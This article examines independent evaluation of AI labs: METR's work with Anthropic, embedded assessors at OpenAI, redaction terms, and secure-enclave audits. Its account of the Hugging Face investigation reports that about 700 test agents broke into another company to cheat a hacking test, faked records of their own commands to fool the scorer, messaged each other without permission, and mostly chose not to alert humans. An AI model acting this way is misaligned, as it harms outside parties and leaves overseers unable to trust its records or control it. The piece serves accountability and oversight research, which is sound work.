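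The right to withdraw can matter even if nobody uses it, because in a dispute over a redaction, METR would know that the company could leave and take all its evidence with it. But some companies might have refused to join a pilot they could not leave, and the public would have learned nothing about them.

METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot, including these terms, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

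METR stands by its conclusions, which should hold if it left out only weak and marginal claims. But judging which claims are marginal is harder for an evaluator that hopes to be invited back. Avoiding comparisons also reduces the pressure on a company with poor monitoring to improve, because readers can't tell which company it is. METR later called the report, perhaps rightly, the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. But it also wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability," and that future assessments should have clearer rules on disclosure.

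### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and most of them ran on an internal research model.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, METR proposed that AI companies keep a log of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally using independent researchers, according to The Decoder. The next day, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

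The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, but its answer was likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test. The test had contributed, because perhaps 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

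The agreement left out three other matters that METR had wanted such investigations to cover:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it

It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and plans for preventing a repeat.

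OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records the investigators read were from July 7 or later. OpenAI itself reported that agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May and were still breaking into its internal systems on July 19.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and could ask for records, but they could not search its systems themselves or query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

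The investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report, and almost everything they learned was non-public. OpenAI used this right to remove some context about how it had trained and used the research model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase others.

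### The fuller data came last

The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they reported gaps in the data. Their main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators made of them |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, later about 285 | They knew too little about how OpenAI had chosen them to draw confident conclusions |
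| August 5–6 | About 285 | The set seemed to contain only a minority of the activity in the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The set contained the vast majority of the relevant activity |

OpenAI had assembled the smaller set by searching for signs of the intrusion. This kind of search finds agents that took known steps in the attack but can miss those that planned or coordinated it. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board where the agents exchanged information.

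The investigators had thought that one name in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it belonged to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what happened, and of what the agents wanted, "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller data, as quoted by Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

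OpenAI deserves some credit for this. In early August the investigators had proposed a much broader set of data, but said they were happy to continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting everything would take too long. It then checked how much was missing and collected a better set anyway. The investigators' right to report the gaps may have helped, since a report based on a minority of the evidence would have been less useful to OpenAI too.

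### How complete the transcripts were

An evaluator usually has no total to compare with the records a company supplies. Here the message board provided one, because the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and each message should also have appeared in the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of the 15 to their writers in the set of 285 transcripts. Because the sample was so small, this result is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but it was enough to show a serious gap. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

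The investigators estimated that the 1,300 transcripts covered the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. But many transcripts had gaps or broke off early, so they estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself. A sample of 100 messages could not have supported a much stronger claim about the agents, because even if the investigators had traced every message to an agent in the set, the rule of three would still allow for about 3% from agents outside it.

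These figures cover only the main board. Agents also communicated in other places, and an agent that joined the attack without using the board might not appear in the data. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. The board's records also came from OpenAI, so the comparison would be less useful for checking a company that wanted to hide something and could edit both sets of data.

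### What each report added

OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the investigators' report. The blog post explains how the incident developed and quotes some of the agents' messages, but doesn't give the number of agents that took part. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack.

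The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, which the blog post does not mention. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had faked a command or its result. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better ones they had missed. The fakes were aimed at the test's automatic scorer, not people, but some ended up in the transcripts that the investigators read.

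The two accounts also differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI's post names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could hide their cheating. OpenAI acknowledges this too, and both reports say the effort was pointless because the scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to evade.

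According to Platformer, a search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to the misbehaviour but did not do so.

OpenAI's technical report covers the matters that the investigators could not examine. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it (OpenAI). Axios reported these missed warnings under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI published facts that embarrassed it, but Wijk and colleagues did not see its report beforehand and had no mandate to check it.

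The same is true of OpenAI's more reassuring claims. OpenAI wrote that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. It also wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both claims may be correct, but they concern safeguards, which the agreement had excluded. OpenAI says advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped it validate its understanding of the incident.

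Hugging Face's account of the incident, published in July, included code and evidence from its own systems that OpenAI's report lacked, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. This gave the investigators at least one outside check. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack took place on July 13, and Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents that day. But the investigators couldn't use Hugging Face's records to determine what happened inside OpenAI.

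### An AI model as the investigators' assistant

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many contained millions of words or word fragments, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation," according to Jackson and Ford. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation.

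Wijk and colleagues found that Sol made mistakes and often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first Sol agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators saw no clear sign that Sol was lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

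A model from another developer would have had a smaller conflict of interest, but OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers could have avoided both problems, though it would probably have been worse at the analysis. With more time, the investigators could also have checked more of Sol's work by hand.

### Was the investigation independent?

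Jackson and Ford objected that the same company had built the model, let it escape, chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. Other critics said no investigation on such terms could be called independent. Cotra partly agreed, writing that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders or share data voluntarily.

The report described hundreds of OpenAI's agents joining an attack that they recognised as outside their task, and tampering with records. This was damaging to OpenAI, so the company evidently did not use its redaction right to suppress all bad news. But the report was mostly about the agents' conduct. OpenAI might have been more inclined to redact findings that managers had ignored a warning, and the agreed questions did not cover whether they had.

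The investigators also wrote at the top of the report that, except where the text said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is better protection than a footnote added after a dispute, because readers know to look for the statement and would notice if it changed. However, it can't cover evidence the investigators never saw, and it depends on their own judgment of what was important. They admitted that some of their drafting and redaction choices reflected a worry that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but, as with the pilot, they stood by their conclusions.

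OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the research model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, and it suggests that OpenAI was not singling out the outside investigators. But it was still OpenAI's decision, and it prevented the investigators from running experiments to find out what the model would have done in a different situation.

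The criticism is right about the investigation's scope but too harsh about its findings. Wijk and colleagues reached their own conclusions, measured the gaps in their evidence and published results unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation and which subjects were closed to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given some evaluators longer on-site access, which can ease the shortage of time but does not by itself change who makes those decisions.

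### What air accident investigators can do

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes under powers that Congress gave it.

| | Investigators at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | OpenAI invited them | The NTSB, under federal law |
| Who sets the questions | The investigators and OpenAI, by agreement | The NTSB |
| How they get evidence | They asked OpenAI for it | They can enter the site, inspect records and issue subpoenas |
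| Who decides what to withhold from the public | OpenAI, for anything non-public | The NTSB, within limits set by law |

The OpenAI investigation differed from an NTSB investigation more in length than in speed. When a small plane crashed off California in January 2024, NTSB investigators arrived two days later to document the wreckage and interview witnesses, and expected to publish a preliminary report within 30 days (Fortune (2024)). The investigators at OpenAI arrived nine days after the company had traced the attack to its agents, and published four weeks later. But an NTSB investigation continues after the preliminary report and often lasts a year or more, whereas OpenAI had agreed only to a brief investigation.

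The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. Airlines and manufacturers lend it engineers who know the aircraft. The companies can propose findings, but they don't write the report. An investigation can therefore rely on a company's experts without becoming less independent, as long as the investigators can demand the evidence if the company stops cooperating. The NTSB is also independent without having the power to punish, since it can't force anyone to adopt its safety recommendations.

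The NTSB doesn't publish everything either. Federal law protects cockpit voice recordings, but after the crash of UPS Flight 2976 the agency released images of the sound, and people used AI to turn them back into audio. The NTSB then suspended public access to its investigation files, according to OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026). An investigator of AI incidents would have similar reasons to withhold details of security flaws, but could make that decision itself rather than leave it to the company.

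A law that only made companies report incidents would not give outsiders the NTSB's powers, and even those powers would not have solved every problem at OpenAI, because investigators can't subpoena records that nobody kept. Airliners must carry flight recorders built to survive a crash, but OpenAI's transcripts had gaps and did not show when each action took place, and the agents had altered some of them.

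## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, several AI companies promised ongoing scrutiny by embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with some of the access its staff have. Anthropic began giving METR such access in October, and OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on September 12. Altman described it as "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised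 to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The pledges left most of the terms open. On September 18, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

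METR's arrangement is different because it is unpaid. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

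Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information so that they can tell the public what they conclude from it. How well this works depends on how much of the evidence they can share.

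### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR published its first major test of deep access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on November 5, 2026. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, outsiders have less time to examine each model before a stronger one exists.

The work ran from August 12 to October 29. It began a month before the September pledges, and most of it took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 working days, compared with a combined 18 at OpenAI for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. METR interviewed about fifteen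 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR had restricted access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could decline individual requests but was more open than METR expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

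The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared two rates:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

An acceleration of 2 means Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they used to in two. METR's answer depended considerably on the method.

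| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to treat task difficulty. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with that judgement.

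METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or the index may have understated how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025. Understating the earlier rate would make the acceleration look larger. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9, but if the true earlier rate was 13.5 points, it would be only 1.4.

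Internal data helped METR in at least two ways. Scores from recent models that Anthropic had not released made it seem more likely that the change in trend was lasting rather than a single jump. An outsider who saw only public releases could not have checked this. Data on training compute let METR rule out with confidence that Anthropic was simply scaling up its training faster.

METR was much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI. Its tentative guess for October 2026 was about 80%, but it thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own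 work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because an engineer may write code in an hour and then wait a week for a training run.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

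Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason and not only a commercial one, because a faster race between developers could be dangerous. But it applies to almost anything that would explain the acceleration. A chart showing which AI tools saved the most research time would be excellent evidence for METR's conclusion, but rivals could also use it to speed up their own research. An assessment of this subject was therefore always likely to have its best evidence redacted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

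The missing evidence also mattered more because much of it was ambiguous. METR wrote that the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently, but without seeing it, readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal," as quoted by Brinsa.

Readers relied heavily on that judgement. AP (2026) reported the finding to mean that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, perhaps less than a year away. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thought the central finding was significant but listed its limits, including the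 redactions. None of these writers could examine the evidence that METR had found most useful.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so it could compare it with the public version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

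METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public version, which said "less than two," could just as easily have imagined 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This is a small but unusually clear case of selective disclosure. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was true, but it left out how close the estimate was and that Anthropic thought it might be wrong in the more worrying direction. In the company's favour, the sentence also left out Anthropic's more reassuring view that the estimate was probably too high. Anthropic also acknowledged in the public report that it was less confident than before, because the most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements (Benzinga (2026)).

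METR's own figure of about two does not show that Anthropic was wrong, because it measures something else. METR compared the present with the past, whatever the cause. Anthropic compared its research with how fast it would be without AI. Suppose models are improving at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, they would be improving at 1.2 times the old rate, so the speed-up from AI is

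2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

which is below two. With an overall acceleration of 3, the same calculation gives 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1. It assumes that the contributions of AI and other factors simply add up, and the 80% is a guess. METR's evidence from October is therefore compatible with either side of the line.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR had seen only the published version of the report, the public would probably not have learned of that view or of the private version's wording. Anthropic's terms were better on disclosure than OpenAI's in 2025, when OpenAI made METR delete even a reference to differences between a draft and a published paper.

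Anthropic made a larger omission elsewhere in the August report by removing an entire incident. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the report and wrote that the incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and that the company could have published it in outline. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Claude is not an independent evaluator of Anthropic, but like METR it could compare the full report with the public version.

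### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some of the terms come from the assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

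| Assessor | Question | Access | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six staff for four months, with selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | The public, in two reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and what did its tests miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The public, on OpenAI's general terms |
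| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | The public, and in full a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own software | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

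Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than outside assessment. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less suited to informing the public about whether they are safe. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that was recently in such talks is an awkward choice of independent assessor.

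OpenAI chose to offer METR a single training run to examine. METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments within the agreed access and resources. The two organizations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Transluce's agreement covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. Companies often use their strongest models internally first, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the models that may matter most for risks inside OpenAI. The board's committee will see the unredacted findings, which is useful if its members are willing to challenge the company's managers. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, based on factors such as security and conflicts of interest.

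Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing this partly addresses a problem in the Meta election project, where outsiders learned of a missed chance to get data only because an observer was present. It doesn't help with data that Transluce does not know to request.

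All of this falls short of what Altman had promised. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." Mowshowitz thought the same of the whole programme, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily.

### What employees can tell an assessor

Talking with staff is one of the main reasons for evaluators to work inside a company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." By Von Arx's reading, only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

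Apollo can speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would make it hard for an employee to raise a safety concern discreetly. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

Under a second rule, Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can report this if OpenAI confirms it in writing, or if Apollo finds the gap in the system's records. If OpenAI declines and the records are missing, Apollo can only say that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

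This rule gives OpenAI the final say over facts that exist only in employees' memories. It makes some sense, because an engineer can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and most auditors would look for confirmation before publishing. Apollo's right to mention a refusal helps, since a report with many refusals would look bad for OpenAI, but readers still won't know what the employees said.

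OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact evidence behind its conclusions. It can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, but almost any unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will also contain confidential information. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, much as METR did at Anthropic. METR's experience suggests that such explanations protect an evaluator's conclusions better than the evidence for them.

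### Risks that begin before release

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best argument for embedding. Until recently, most outside tests examined the final version of a model shortly before its release. But a model can do serious harm while the company is still training it or using it internally, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

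Apollo cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example, correctly arguing that no test of a finished product could have prevented it, because the agents ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented it either. OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June and did not stop the hacking test. An evaluator limited to one training run or a selection of transcripts might never have heard of those warnings. One with access to internal alerts and messages might have, but would still have needed someone at OpenAI to listen.

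Even an evaluator with full access may give the public very little evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. For its November assessment, METR had enough access to form a view about acceleration, but almost everyone else can read that view without seeing most of the evidence behind it. An evaluator's record of good judgement is some evidence that its conclusions are right. Readers would learn a good deal more if Anthropic let another qualified organisation examine the redacted material and report whether it agreed, and no secrets would reach competitors.

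### Access that the company can take back

A more fundamental objection is that evaluators can't be a real check on a company that can revoke their access. The worry is realistic, since METR has admitted that the hope of future cooperation influenced some of its choices in earlier work, and Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1.

There is also some evidence against the objection. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's complaints included the company's reliance on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This case shows that criticism does not automatically end the relationship, though it can't show how Anthropic would respond to a finding that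 threatened a product launch.

Public promises also make withdrawing access more embarrassing. If Anthropic dismissed METR's team, journalists and legislators would want to know why. Reducing access gradually, by declining a few more requests each month, would cause less embarrassment. Regular disclosure of refused requests, which Transluce has secured from OpenAI, would make a gradual reduction easier to notice. Revocable access still has value, since METR has published facts that Anthropic had kept private. But the objection is right that nobody should count on such access when the company has most to lose.

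### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has likened METR's team to resident bank examiners, government officials who work full time inside the largest American banks. The daily work is similar in that both groups sit among the staff, read internal records and follow an institution over months instead of inspecting it once. Both also keep much of what they see confidential.

Bank examiners have far more power than METR, which can only publish its findings or try to persuade Anthropic to make changes. Federal law entitles examiners to see a bank's books, and the bank can't choose or remove them. If they find unsafe practices, the regulator can order the bank to change those practices and fine it if it doesn't.

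Confidentiality therefore weakens METR much more than it weakens bank examiners. Examiners' reports on individual banks are secret, but the system can still work because the people who read them have the power to act on them. Nobody with comparable power routinely receives METR's full findings. Publication is METR's main way to put pressure on a company, so a redaction that would matter little in a bank examination can remove most of METR's influence.

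The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees those banks must pay, so a bank can't withhold funding from an examiner it dislikes. Anthropic's payment to Accenture could work similarly if every developer had to pay into a common fund and someone other than the developers chose the evaluators.

Even legal powers do not guarantee good supervision. Examiners who spend years in one bank can come to see things as its managers do, and they sometimes find problems without getting them fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator at an AI company faces the same social pressure and has fewer ways to make the company fix problems.

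### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR and Transluce, who would benefit from better terms. The letter sets out five conditions, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements meet to different degrees.

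| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Largely met: METR takes no payment and controls its methods and conclusions | Met by Transluce on payment and largely on editing, doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to report disagreements | Partly met: Anthropic has other evaluators, but they get less access | Largely met, though all four work on alignment and safeguards |
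| Openness about methods, terms and evidence, with redactions only for critical interests | Partly met: METR can describe what is missing, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Partly met: the assessors can explain their limits, but Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Protection against retaliation, including secure funding | Partly met at best: no fee to lose, but METR needs Anthropic's consent for access | Partly met at best for Transluce, for the same reason |
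| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Promised since October, but Anthropic could refuse requests for the November assessment | Not met |

Anthropic comes closer to the access the letter calls for, while OpenAI has brought in a wider range of outside expertise on its chosen subjects. Accenture helps companies deploy AI, so it might not meet the letter's first condition, which rules out evaluators with other significant business ties to the developer. The letter allows developers to pay evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings.

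The third condition is the most demanding in practice. It allows redactions to protect intellectual property, so Anthropic could argue that its November redactions qualified. But the letter allows redactions only to protect "critical interests." It also calls for a time limit on the redaction process, though it doesn't require companies to ever release what they redact. A secret about training methods may lose most of its commercial value within a year or two, especially if progress has doubled in speed. Setting a date for releasing the redacted evidence would at least let others check METR's estimate later.

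The letter also asks for prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards. Transluce has this, since it can take concerns about access or redactions directly to the safety committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

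## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

METR saw evidence at Anthropic that it could not show to anyone else, so readers had to rely on its judgement. If an evaluator only wants a number, such as how often a model gives harmful answers, a program can calculate it from the company's files, and only the result has to leave the company. Both sides then need assurance that the program did what they agreed and used the right files.

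In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets evaluators run any process on a model without copying its parameters. They would have preferred evaluations on site at the company, but considered them unfeasible at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted a few evaluators to their premises. Remote access could serve many more, including small groups that can't send staff to a company for months.

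### OpenMined's trial on private training data

The simplest method is for the evaluator to write the code and the company to run it. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, tried it with the AI research group EleutherAI and described the trial in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*. EleutherAI held a language model's training data, more than 200,000 documents that the evaluator could not read. Most came from public collections, but the UK AI Security Institute had supplied a private set with a lot of sensitive information about three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous pathogens.

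The evaluator first received mock data in the same format as the real documents but with none of their contents. It wrote a keyword search, tested it on the mock data and sent the code to EleutherAI. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents, inspected the results and released a summary.

| Search term | Share of relevant documents found | Share of flagged documents that were relevant |
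|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 60% | 11% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% |

The search was good enough to establish that the training data contained information about the agents. Finding nothing would have been less convincing, because a search that misses 43% of relevant documents can easily miss the only one or two in a dataset. The evaluator also can't calculate these percentages without knowing which documents are relevant, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure how well their code works before they send it.

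The trial kept the documents private, but the evaluator had to trust EleutherAI to run the code as written and on the promised data. OpenMined acknowledged that its software still needed a way to guarantee this. The need for trust would be the main problem with a developer that had something to hide, though it was a minor one with a research group that had volunteered for a demonstration.

### An enclave audit, step by step

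A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and is designed to keep out even the computer's owner. It can run an evaluator's code on a company's files without either side seeing everything the other has.

Enclave audits also use cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. By publishing a hash, a company therefore commits itself to a particular file without showing it to anyone.

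A typical audit could work like this:

1. The company publishes a hash of its model or dataset.
2. The evaluator writes the test code and supplies the test questions.
3. Both sides read and approve the program that will control the enclave, including its rules on which results may leave.
4. The enclave starts and creates an encryption key. The chip measures the program that is running and signs a statement containing that measurement and the key. This is hardware attestation.
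5. Each side checks the signature and compares the measurement with the program it approved. It then encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them.
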